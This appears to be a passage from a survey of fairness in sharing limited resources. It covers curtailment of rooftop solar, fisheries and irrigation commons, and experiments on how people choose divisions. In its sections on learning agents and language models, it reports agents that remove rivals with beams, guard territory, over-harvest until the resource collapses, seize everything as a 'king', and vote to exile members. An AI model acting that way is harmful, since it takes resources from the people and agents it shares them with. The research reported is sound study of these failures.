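A household has a good outcome if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Its unsupplied energy and its interruption time are both at or below the 75th percentile, the level that three quarters of households do not exceed.
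2. Its compensation is at or above the 75th percentile.

In the main scenario, the smallest-total method had the worst Jain and Gini scores but the smallest gap between households with and without panels, slightly favouring those without. The proportional and min-max methods both favoured households with panels.

Changing the distance between homes changed the result.

| Cable length between homes | Voltage violations | Overloads | Method closest to parity |
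|---|---|---|---|
| 5–20 metres | 0 | 127 | Smallest total |
| 10–40 metres (main scenario) | 3,804 | 168 | Smallest total |
| 20–80 metres | 5,552 | 197 | Min-max |

With short cables, the smallest-total method achieved parity between households with and without panels, while the other two methods slightly favoured those without. With long cables, the gaps were large again, and the min-max method had the smallest.

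Much of the advantage for solar owners comes from the compensation rate. The operator pays 30 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cuts, whereas exporting that kilowatt-hour would have earned only 10. A household can therefore profit when the operator limits its panels, without having to switch anything off at home. Methods that spread these cuts more widely probably bring more solar households above the compensation threshold.

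### Why the indices cannot detect a gap between groups

The Jain index and the Gini coefficient stay the same if two households swap cuts. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) calls this property anonymity. It is desirable when participants differ only in name, but it means neither measure can depend on which households have panels.

Suppose eight households, four with panels and four without, lose 24 kilowatt-hours in total. A loss of 2 kilowatt-hours or less counts as a good outcome.

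| Allocation | Losses with panels | Losses without panels | Jain index | Gini coefficient | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Q | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1 |
| R | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Allocations P and Q contain the same eight numbers, so they get the same score on every anonymous measure, including the total, the largest loss and the min-max ratio. In P, however, households with panels are three times as likely to have a good outcome as households without them, and they lose an average of 2 kilowatt-hours, compared with 4 for the others.

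De Winkel and colleagues conclude that the two indices are inadequate for judging fairness between groups. This conclusion follows from the formulas alone. The simulation also provides evidence that the two kinds of measure can rank methods in opposite orders on a plausible grid.

Allocation R has perfect parity, yet two households bear the entire loss. An operator that tracked only parity would miss them, and one that tracked only the Jain index would miss the gap in P. Reporting group averages alongside the largest individual loss would reveal both problems.

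De Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues (2026), in *The power of assumptions*, reviewed 52 articles on algorithms for managing overloaded local grids. Most of the articles compared households only with others that had the same technology, such as solar panels. Proportional rules appeared in 38 of the articles and min-max rules in three.

### How far the result depends on the definition

The simulated gap depends heavily on the study's threshold for a good outcome. Gaps grew when de Winkel and colleagues used the 50th percentile and shrank when they used the 90th. They shrank partly because, at the 90th percentile, at most a tenth of households can fail on energy and at most a tenth on time. At least 80 per cent therefore have a good outcome, which leaves little room for a gap.

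Percentiles also make the test relative. If every loss and payment doubled, the thresholds would double too, and parity would stay the same.

A more serious problem arises if fewer than a quarter of households receive compensation. The 75th percentile of compensation is then zero, so every household meets the second condition and parity is exactly 1, however unfairly the operator has divided the cuts. This may have happened in another scenario, where the operator paid solar owners only what they would have earned by exporting. Their net gain was then zero, and parity under the smallest-total method rose to 1.0. That method had concentrated the cuts in demand on few households, so there may have been too few paid households left to raise the 75th percentile above zero.

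The same scenario reduced the gap under the other two methods, although solar owners kept a slight advantage. This supports the view that compensation causes much of the gap. Yet in a separate test, reducing compensation by 10, 25 or 50 per cent did not affect the parity results. A percentile threshold depends on how households rank, so payments can fall a long way before any household crosses it. Parity is therefore a poor measure of how much money solar owners gain.

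Counting compensation as a good outcome is questionable, because a household can have the longest interruptions in the neighbourhood and still pass if its payment is in the top quarter. That is reasonable if the payment makes up for the loss, but not for someone who needed the electricity for heating or medical equipment. A gap between groups could also be justified. De Winkel and colleagues note that households that use a lot of power may deserve more cuts because they contribute more to the overload.

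The simulation also covers only one stylised grid and one year. The researchers set the transformer's limit and the guaranteed supply low to produce enough cuts to study. The simulated households do not change their habits in response to cuts. The simplified electrical model overestimates voltages, so it probably limits solar exports too often and pays solar panel owners too much. The smallest-total method settles ties arbitrarily, and a different way of settling them could produce a different gap, particularly with short cables, where overloads were the only problem.

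Even the ranking of the methods changed with cable length, so the study supports monitoring the gaps between groups on each grid more than it supports using the method with the smallest total everywhere.

### A household's place on the line

A household's location along the line affects voltage problems but has little effect on transformer overloads. Solar power exported from the end of the line travels through more cable, so it raises the voltage there more than the same amount exported near the substation.

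Suppose two homes share a cable. Home A is halfway along it and exports 6 kilowatts, and Home B is at the end and exports 3. In the simplified model, the voltage rise at the end is proportional to A's exports plus twice B's, because B's power crosses both halves of the cable. The rise is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12 units, above the limit of 9.

| Method | Cut for A | Cut for B | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
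| Min-max | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Each kilowatt cut from B lowers the voltage twice as much as one cut from A, so the smallest-total method takes the entire cut from B, even though B exports half as much as A. With equal cuts, B loses half a kilowatt less than under that method and A loses one kilowatt more.

*Analysis of Fairness-promoting Optimization Schemes of Photovoltaic Curtailments for Voltage Regulation* (Gupta and Molzahn, 2024) describes this disadvantage for customers at the end of a line. Matt and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation of five households in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt. Minimising the total cut produced very unequal cuts that depended on each household's electrical distance from the substation. Maximising the product of the households' exports (proportional fairness in the logarithmic sense) also produced rather unequal cuts.

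Making the cuts equal requires deciding what to equalise. Suppose one home generates 6 kilowatts and uses 1, another generates 4 and uses 3, and the operator must remove 2 kilowatts. For simplicity, assume that location makes no difference.

| What the rule equalises | Cut for the home using 1 | Cut for the home using 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of output kept | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Fraction of exports kept | 1.67 | 0.33 |
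| Exports, up to a common cap | 2 | 0 |
| Size of the cut | 1 | 1 |

Matt and colleagues show that all four rules are versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and differ only in the level they guarantee each household and the level they treat as its maximum. The first rule guarantees nothing, while the second guarantees that households can use their own solar power, so the rules differ in what a household is entitled to before the sharing starts. Cuts of equal size are not always possible, since a small installation may produce less than the required cut.

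An operator can also even out cuts over time. Gupta and Molzahn describe a method that uses past cuts to set each household's weight in the next decision, so that households spared earlier become more likely to lose output. This resembles the dynamic rule for computing clusters. *Model-Free Approach to Fair Solar PV Curtailment Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that aiming for fairness over a whole day leaves more flexibility than requiring it at every moment.

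### What it costs to remove the disadvantage

Home A's extra cut in the example is part of the price of fairness. De Carvalho and colleagues observe that operators usually bear this price, through higher costs or less renewable power, but that households in stronger parts of the grid also lose out when they give up output for those at the end. In *Fair Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources with Volt-Var Control and PV Curtailment* (2022), the most expensive fair scheme raised the cost the operator was minimising by 15.3 per cent.

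Fairness can reduce the total much more when operators decide how much solar capacity each household may install. In *Fairness for distribution network hosting capacity*, Rubbers, Kerckhove and colleagues (2025) compared maximising total capacity with giving everyone equal capacity on four real lines in north-west England.

| Line | Connections | Largest total (kW) | Total with equal shares (kW) | Loss | Equal share (kW) |
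|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 658 | 520 | 21% | 130 |
| Medium, with short branches | 23 | 699 | 442 | 37% | 19 |
| Medium, mostly unbranched | 30 | 922 | 325 | 65% | 11 |
| Large, with many branches | 175 | 1,575 | 937 | 41% | 5.4 |

The loss is greatest on the long, mostly unbranched line, where the weakest point limits everyone. Without an equality rule, most of the capacity goes to connections near the substation.

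These percentages overstate what real households would lose. On the large line, the allocation with the largest total puts about 1,000 kilowatts of solar capacity at a single connection, more than any ordinary roof could hold. The French simulation assumed 3 kilowatts per solar home, and every household on all four lines could install that much within the equal share. Equal shares reduce the total installed only when some households want more than their share and have room for it. Rubbers and colleagues also require strictly equal capacity, which a max-min rule would not, so the loss under max-min could be smaller.

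Some operators currently let each home's inverter, the device that connects its panels to the grid, react to the local voltage by itself. For them, this automatic control may also be a better comparison than a perfect total. Lusis, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *Reducing the Unfairness of Coordinated Inverter Dispatch in PV-Rich Distribution Networks* (2020) that central coordination with a fairness goal wasted less solar power than automatic control, especially where solar output was high relative to demand. *The Added Value of Coordinating Inverter Control* (2020) similarly reports that with modest efforts to even out the cuts, homes near the transformer lost more output and homes at the end of the line exported more, but total losses were still lower than with uncoordinated inverters.

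## Harvesters drawing on a resource that regrows

In a fishery, forest or pasture, what users leave behind determines how much they can share next time, whereas the sunlight on a roof does not depend on how neighbours divided the power last month. Harvesting too much can therefore ruin everyone who depends on the resource, even if they divide the harvest equally.

### Five fishers on a lake

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. At the end of each month the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the fishers take 50 tonnes from a full lake, the other 50 grow back to 100, so they can take 50 every month. If they take everything, nothing grows back.

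The table compares three plans over a year. In the second, the fishers take 6, 11, 11, 11 and 11 tonnes a month.

| Plan | Yearly catches | Total | Smallest | Min-max ratio | Jain index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in month 1 | 20 each | 100 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 a month, split unequally | 72, 132, 132, 132, 132 | 600 | 72 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 50 a month, split equally | 120 each | 600 | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

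Emptying the lake scores perfectly on all three equality measures and ranks above the unequal plan. But the worst-off fisher under the unequal plan catches 3.6 times as much as anyone gets from emptying the lake. That fisher would still be better off than under emptying with any catch above 1.67 tonnes a month, even though the min-max ratio could then be as low as 0.14.

The max-min rule selects the third plan, which also ties for the largest total, so fairness does not reduce the total here. But the plan is hard to keep to. If one fisher takes an extra tonne from the full lake, 49 tonnes remain and grow to 98. The group must then catch 48 tonnes instead of 50 to refill the lake. If all five share that loss equally, each loses 0.4 tonnes, so the fisher who took the extra tonne is still 0.6 tonnes ahead. Every fisher is tempted to do the same, and if they all do, the stock collapses. Economists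 call this the tragedy of the commons.

### Learning agents that could shut others out

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied the problem with twelve software agents that learned by trial and error as they moved around a grid collecting apples. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby had a 10 per cent chance of growing a new one at each time step. The chance was 1 per cent with one or two nearby and zero with none, so a patch that agents stripped stayed bare until the game restarted after 1,000 steps.

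Each agent learned separately and earned rewards only for its own apples. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit earned no direct reward, but it left more apples for the remaining agents.

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe how such a group was doing, and defined four measures. The last two columns apply them to the lake, with months as the time steps.

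| Measure | What it records | Everything in month 1 | 50 a month, split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward per time step | 8.3 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient | 1 | 1 |
| Sustainability | Average time at which agents collect rewards | month 1 | month 6.5 |
| Peace | Average number of agents not removed from the game | 5 | 5 |

Training went through three phases. At first the agents wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games, they harvested so well that they stripped the grid halfway through each game, so their totals fell. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about game 1,500, they learned to use the beam against one another. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples lasted, and efficiency rose slightly above its original level while peace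 declined.

In a separate experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It learned to guard a small territory and kept the apples there growing. It collected more than the other agents, which generally exhausted the rest of the grid.

Perolat and colleagues then gave all agents the beam again and varied the walls on the map. Equality was lower on maps whose regions had a single entrance, which one agent could guard, than on maps with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer.

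This is good evidence that exclusion can produce inequality among agents with identical abilities. It does not show whether exclusion harms the worst-off, because the equality measure would also fall if the guard gained and nobody else lost. Comparing the smallest return on each map would show whether it does.

The highest average return also required inequality. Late in training, an agent that used the beam did better than one that did not, whatever the others chose. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it, and those seven would have earned less than the agents that did.

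### Language models as fishers

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of five agents run by the same language model share the lake. Their simulation, GovSim, has two other versions with equivalent rules, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories pollute. Each month the agents privately choose how much to take, then see everyone's choices and talk. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

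GovSim records how many months the resource survives, the share of runs that last all 12, each agent's gain, efficiency, equality and over-use. Efficiency is the total catch as a percentage of 600 tonnes, capped at 100. A group that took 50 tonnes a month through November and then emptied the lake in December would catch 650 tonnes and score 100, so a score of 100 does not show that anything is left for the next year.

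GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, keeping the resource going for the full year in 53 per cent of runs. The table gives averages over the three versions, with equality as a percentage. If the agents sustained the resource and shared it equally, each would receive 120.

| Model | Months survived | Gain per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 20.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.1 | 20.3 | 91.2 |
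| GPT-4 | 3.9 | 31.5 | 91.4 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 6.9 | 58.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 66.0 | 94.4 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude-3 Opus have almost the same equality score, but agents running on Opus gained nearly three times as much, so ranking the models by equality alone would miss the main difference between them.

Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a norm, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. The equality score fell from 94.4 to 71.7 and the average gain from 66 to 34.8. In some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less. *Social Priors* (October 2026) reports a worse outcome with an agent trained to be antisocial. No group lasted 12 months when it included one such agent among four that could sustain the fishery by themselves.

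Newer models often manage a common pool well as equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models in groups of four, and GPT-5 and o3 sustained the pool in every run. But the game was easier than GovSim. A dollar taken from the pool paid the taker a third of a dollar, while a dollar left there paid each of the four agents a quarter. An agent therefore earned slightly more by taking, but the group earned the most when no one took anything.

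Borah then made one agent a "king", who moved last and could take everything the others had left. With a king, GPT-5 groups failed in every run, after an average of 3.8 rounds, and their total payoff fell from 925 to 185. Across all eleven models, the king's advantage lowered payoff equality by only 14.6 per cent, while the survival rate fell by 72.7 per cent, so the equality index greatly understated the damage.

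Power can also help if the group chooses who holds it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GovSim with random regrowth, in which agents elected a leader based on a proposed harvesting policy. Elected leadership raised the total catch measure by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent. The leaders could only persuade, since each agent still chose its own catch.

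### When the lake cannot feed everyone

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added a minimum need to the fishery of 7 tonnes a round for each of five agents. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and one that runs out of savings leaves the game permanently. The paper tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, none of which were among the strongest of late 2026.

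In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls from 100 tonnes to 56, so the sustainable catch falls to 28, exactly enough for four agents. Dividing it equally among five gives each 5.6, and if their savings run out together, none survives. The max-min rule leads to this equal division when applied to catches. If the benefit is instead survival, with 1 for an agent that survives and 0 for one that does not, leximin ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) above (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), as does a threshold view. Egalitarian reasoning can therefore lead to saving four agents or none, depending on whether the benefit is measured in catches or survival.

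When agents could not make laws, an average of 3.12 survived if fish were abundant and 0.45 if fish were fatally scarce. The Gini coefficient of their holdings rose only from 0.079 to 0.082.

Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. With abundant fish, the share of runs that reached the end without starvation rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although after a correction for multiple comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Under fatal scarcity, the share was 2.5 per cent.

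Two changes each raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent. Letting the agents reason at greater length produced eleven successful runs, all of which involved removing members. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units also produced eleven, but in ten of them all five members stayed. The two rates are identical because the measure counts starvation as failure but not exile. The German energy communities had the same problem, since a group could improve its fairness score by leaving people out.

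Agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Rehm put one removal law to repeated votes. Agents approved it on 8.3 per cent of ballots when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and on 54.7 per cent when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so they had understood the law.

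### Building fairness into the objective

A designer can also change what learning agents try to achieve. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) compares several objectives on the GovSim fishery, using simple learning programs instead of language models.

| What each of five agents learns from | Months survived | Average catch | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own catch | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
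| The group's average catch, with much random exploration | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| The group's average catch, with less exploration | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| The catch that would be best if everyone took it | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the fish survive for a year but the fishers catch almost nothing, which is the opposite failure from emptying the lake. In the third row, the agents learned roughly how much the group should take but not how to divide it. An equality score of 0.70 is low for five agents, because the score would be 0.80 even if one caught nothing and the other four split the catch equally.

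The last row comes from Kant-Q, an algorithm named after Kant's idea of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow. Each agent updates its estimates only when all agents happen to make the same choice. The group caught 600 tonnes, compared with 565 for the best team-reward learners, so equality did not reduce the catch here. The catch per agent was the same with 200 agents.

Two Kant-Q agents that explored independently learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game, but five agents exploring the fishery independently rarely made the same choice, so they learned little. They caught an average of 50 tonnes each, and the lake lasted 5.4 months. The groups that reached 120 tonnes had agreed on a random seed beforehand, so they all tried the same actions at the same time. Kant-Q also cannot detect or punish an agent that ignores the rule, and it applies only if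 all agents are in the same position.

When harvesters earn different profits per kilogram, sharing the catch fairly lowers total profit. Suppose five fishers share 50 kilograms. Four earn 2 euros of profit per kilogram, and the fifth, who has higher fuel costs, earns 1. Giving the whole catch to the first four earns 100 euros, while equal catches earn 90. Equalising profits requires giving the fifth fisher 16.7 kilograms and the others 8.3 each. Each fisher then earns 16.7 euros, for a total of 83.3. The max-min rule therefore lowers total profit by 17 per cent from its maximum.

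When an objective includes the smallest benefit, the period over which benefits are measured matters. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two players who want to go out together, though one prefers a film and the other a ballet. In each round, whoever chooses first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If the same player always chooses first, that player has 20 after ten rounds and the other has 10, whereas if they take turns, each has 15.

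Raising the minimum from 10 to 15 leaves the total at 30. But a program that added up the smallest reward in each round would give the same result in both cases, because that reward is always 1. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator, a program that decides who leads, instead estimates each player's total return separately and then takes the minimum. It also keeps a record of past rewards, so that it can let players lead again if they have treated others fairly.

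Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, describe a less extreme measure, the generalised Gini function. It sorts benefits from smallest to largest, multiplies them by weights that never increase, and adds the results. For the five fishers, a weight of 0.4 on the smallest catch and 0.15 on each of the others gives a score of 20 for emptying the lake, 108 for the unequal plan and 120 for the equal one. Putting all the weight on the smallest catch gives the max-min rule, and equal weights give the average.

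Kumar and Yeoh's method applies such a function without retraining the agents. A central program takes each agent's existing estimate of what an action is worth, calculates how much that gain would improve fairness, and adjusts the estimate before dividing the resource. It maximises

(1 − β) × total benefit + β × fairness,

where β is between 0 and 1. The fairness term can be a weighted ordering, but it can also be a pure measure of spread such as the variance, with a minus sign.

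Measures of spread are dangerous in a fishery because they can favor emptying the lake. The yearly catches have a variance of 576 under the unequal plan and zero if the fishers empty the lake. If those are the only two plans available, emptying the lake scores higher whenever β is above about 0.46. If the fairness term is instead the smallest catch or the weighted ordering, emptying the lake always scores lower, because it is worse on both terms.

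Equal influence over a decision also differs from equal benefits. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) gives an example in which three agents choose repeatedly between two options. The first gives 1 to each of two agents and nothing to the third, and the second gives 1 to the third agent and nothing to the other two.

| Aim | How often the group takes the first option | Average benefits | Total | Loss from the largest total |
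|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | always | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Equal voice | two thirds of the time | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | 1.67 | 17% |
| Max-min | half the time | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |

Under equal voice, each agent controls a third of the decisions and uses them for its favourite option. Caiata and colleagues prove that this aim is, in general, incompatible with the outcome-based ones. In their experiments, equal voice usually reduced total benefit or equality only slightly, whereas aiming at outcomes reduced some agents' influence much more.

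### A learned rule for human groups

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, tested a learned allocation rule on people. In their game, an allocator repeatedly divides a pool among several players. Each player decides how much of their share to return, and whatever they return grows before the next round. If too many players keep what they receive, the pool runs out.

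The simple rule of equal shares keeps rewarding players who return nothing. Sharing in proportion to past returns rewards cooperation, but it can shut players out. Suppose two players start with equal shares, and one always returns everything while the other always returns half. If each new share is proportional to the last amount returned, the second player's share falls from a half to a third, then a fifth, then a ninth. A player with almost nothing has little chance to win back a larger share by cooperating.

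Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an allocator on these simulated players to maximise their total return. The resulting rule was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much. With real groups, it produced a larger surplus than the simple rules, and the players made roughly equal gains.

The allocator kept everyone involved because each player who returned money made the pool grow, even though it had no instruction to promote equality. This is strong evidence that total benefit and equality can support each other when a resource regrows, though the result depends on people being able to contribute. The researchers also used the learned rule to design a simpler one that they could explain to players. The simpler rule performed about as well, and players liked it more.

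### Benefits in proportion to costs

Real fisheries, forests and canals often need upkeep as well as limits on use. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that communities had managed for generations with others that had failed. One of the eight principles she drew from the lasting cases is that the rules for taking from a resource should match the rules for maintaining it, so that members' benefits are proportional to the labour, materials or money they put in.

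Suppose the five fishers spend 6, 11, 11, 11 and 11 days a month protecting the lake's spawning grounds. The unequal split of 6, 11, 11, 11 and 11 tonnes is then exactly proportional to their contributions, so its meritocratic index is 0. Equal catches of 10 tonnes would have an index of 2 tonnes. An observer who knew only the min-max ratio of 0.55 could not tell whether the first fisher was a victim of the others or had done less work.

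Ostrom's reason for proportionality was mainly practical. If some people receive most of the benefits while others bear most of the costs, those who lose out stop maintaining the resource and following the rules. This differs from the claim that hard workers morally deserve more, which Rawls rejected. Proportional shares could even satisfy Rawls's difference principle if the resource would otherwise collapse and leave the worst-off with less.

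Irrigation provides much of the field evidence. Ostrom found that long-lasting systems set water fees in different ways, but that the farmers who received the most water also paid the most. In the *zanjeras*, irrigation associations in the northern Philippines, each membership share entitles its holder to land and obliges them to provide a matching share of labour and materials. Some associations compensate their officials with plots at the far end of the canal. The officials benefit only if water reaches that end, so the arrangement also protects the members there, who are the easiest to neglect.

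Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found good support for Ostrom's principles overall. They separated proportionality from the requirement that rules suit local conditions, because a community can meet one without the other. But the evidence is mostly observational. Communities that share burdens fairly may also trust one another more or monitor one another better, so it is hard to say how much of their success comes from proportionality.

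In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), Ostrom and Roy Gardner pointed out that farmers near the head of an irrigation canal can take water before it reaches those at the tail. But if the canal needs a lot of repair each year, the farmers at the head also need the labour of those at the tail, which gives those farmers bargaining power. Permanent headworks, the structures that divert water from a river, reduce the need for that labour. Ostrom and Gardner compared irrigation systems in Nepal and found a larger gap in water supply between head and tail in systems with permanent headworks.

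Rewarding contribution can therefore protect a badly placed farmer only while the others need that farmer's contribution. A household too old or ill to dig gains nothing from the bargain, though the max-min rule would still give it water.

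## Which divisions people and language models choose

In most of the shared systems described so far, a designer or a small group chose the rule. Economists have run experiments in which ordinary people choose a rule or a division, usually with real money at stake. More recently, computer scientists have given language models similar tasks.

### Choosing a rule without knowing your income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, reported 98 experiments that imitated Rawls's veil of ignorance. Students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw worked in groups of five. In most of the experiments, each group tried to agree on a rule for distributing income. The students could propose their own rules, but they started with four:

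- the highest minimum income, which is the max-min rule
- the highest average income
- the highest average among distributions that give everyone at least a set minimum, called a floor
- the highest average among distributions that keep the gap between top and bottom within a set limit

After discussing for an average of about 25 minutes, the students voted by secret ballot. If they all agreed on a rule, the experimenters selected a set of payments that fitted it. If they did not, the experimenters selected a set at random. Either way, they assigned each student to an income class at random, so nobody could know which income a rule would bring them.

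Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, one chose max-min and ten chose the highest average. The highest average above a floor was the choice of 78 per cent of groups. Only seven groups failed to reach a required unanimous decision, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters ended the discussion at the first impasse.

The floor rule and the max-min rule differ once everyone is above the floor. In the earlier choice between incomes of (40, 60) and (39, 200), the floor rule selects the second if the floor is 35, while max-min selects the first. The students' favourite is close to restricted utility, the main rival to Rawls's difference principle. Many of them wanted to protect the poor but thought a high floor would discourage work. One student wanted to be rich, but without "the feeling that there are people hungry".

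The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. Among the 61 groups whose figures Frohlich and Oppenheimer analysed, the floor ranged from 2,000 to 24,000 dollars a year. It averaged slightly above 10,000 dollars, which the researchers took as the poverty line, at each of the three North American universities, and almost 20,000 in Poland. Members' attitudes to redistribution explained 44 per cent of the variation. As one student noticed, a very high floor has much the same effect as the max-min rule, so two groups that chose the same rule could still want very different distributions.

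Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the wording and the stakes. One version left out every mention of justice. Others lowered the worst incomes in the practice rounds or presented the payments as losses from a 40-dollar credit. None of these changes significantly altered the floors that groups chose, but each comparison had at most seven groups on either side and could easily have missed a moderate effect. A bad result in the laboratory meant only a small payment, so the experiments could not test Rawls's argument about outcomes that people could not accept.

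People may prefer a guaranteed minimum more out of caution than out of concern for others. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) found that participants' preferences for redistribution became more extreme as they grew more certain of their own incomes. This suggests most of them had wanted redistribution as insurance against bad luck.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) found more evidence of concern for fairness. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees. Some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The assistant could either raise the total harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, or give priority to the members with the worst fields.

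Participants who did not know which field they would have chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who knew. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning which field they had. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference, and participants who chose without knowing their field more often gave fairness as their reason. This is evidence that they were not only protecting themselves against getting a bad field, although people may describe a cautious choice as a fair one.

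The greater support for helping the worst-off does not contradict the earlier vote for a floor, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles. A participant who wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum harvest and then raise the total had to pick whichever seemed closer.

### Total benefit, the smallest benefit or equality

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, recruited 586 students from introductory economics courses in Berlin. Each student chose one of three ways to divide money among three people. In most versions, a later draw assigned the positions, and only the choice of the person in the second position counted.

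The table shows four of the thirteen versions, each with 30 students. The middle number in each division is the chooser's own payment in German marks, and division A always has the largest total.

| Version | A | B | C | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser in the middle | 21, 9, 3 | 17, 9, 4 | 13, 9, 5 | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| Chooser richest | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | 27% | 20% | 53% |
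| Chooser poorest | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| A better for both others | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | 70% | 27% | 3% |

In the first two versions, the max-min rule selects C. For each extra mark the poorest person gets, the richer of the other two recipients loses 4 marks when the chooser is in the middle and 3 marks when the chooser is richest. More students chose C when the loss was 3 marks, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance.

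In the last version, A has the largest total and the largest minimum, but it puts one person further ahead of the chooser. Most students still preferred it. In a variation where choosing A meant receiving 7 marks instead of 9, 77 per cent chose it.

Engelmann and Strobel concluded that concern for the total, concern for the smallest payment, and some self-interest could explain most of the choices. Dislike of inequality added little to the explanation. Their clearest test of that dislike was the version in which the chooser was poorest, because the smallest payment there is always 4. A third of the students still chose C, the most equal division. Leximin also selects C, since the second-smallest payment rises from 5 to 7, so those students may have wanted to help the next-poorest person rather than narrow the gaps.

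In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) suspected that economics students were unusual. They repeated two of the versions with other people, who knew in advance that their choice would count. The table gives the results for the version with the poorest chooser.

| Participants | Number | Chose the largest total | Chose the most equal division |
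|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Other students and finance employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% |

The results were similar when the chooser was in the middle. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the most equal division, but political views made almost no difference. Fehr and colleagues point out that economics students both chose their subject and learned in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. The experiment cannot show whether their choice of subject or their teaching explains the results, but it does show that the Berlin results are poor evidence about people in general.

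Fehr and colleagues also criticised the statistical case against inequality aversion. Some of the variables in the Berlin analysis were exact combinations of others, so the researchers had to leave at least one out. Leaving out a different one could make concern for the total look irrelevant.

### Earnings from luck and from merit

The participants in these games had no reason to think anyone deserved more than anyone else. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, added such a reason. They hired 1,334 people through an online labour market to do short tasks, then paired them so that one worker in each pair initially earned 6 dollars and the other nothing. They also recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians as spectators. Each spectator, who had nothing to gain, decided whether to move money between the two workers in one pair.

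The researchers randomly assigned the spectators to three versions:

- **Luck:** a lottery had decided who earned the 6 dollars.
- **Merit:** the more productive worker had earned them.
- **Costly redistribution:** a lottery had decided, and each dollar given to the loser cost the winner 2 dollars.

Across all three versions, 63 per cent of Norwegians and 42 per cent of Americans split the money equally, while 15 per cent of Norwegians and 32 per cent of Americans left the earnings as they were. In both countries, spectators accepted much more inequality when it came from merit than from luck.

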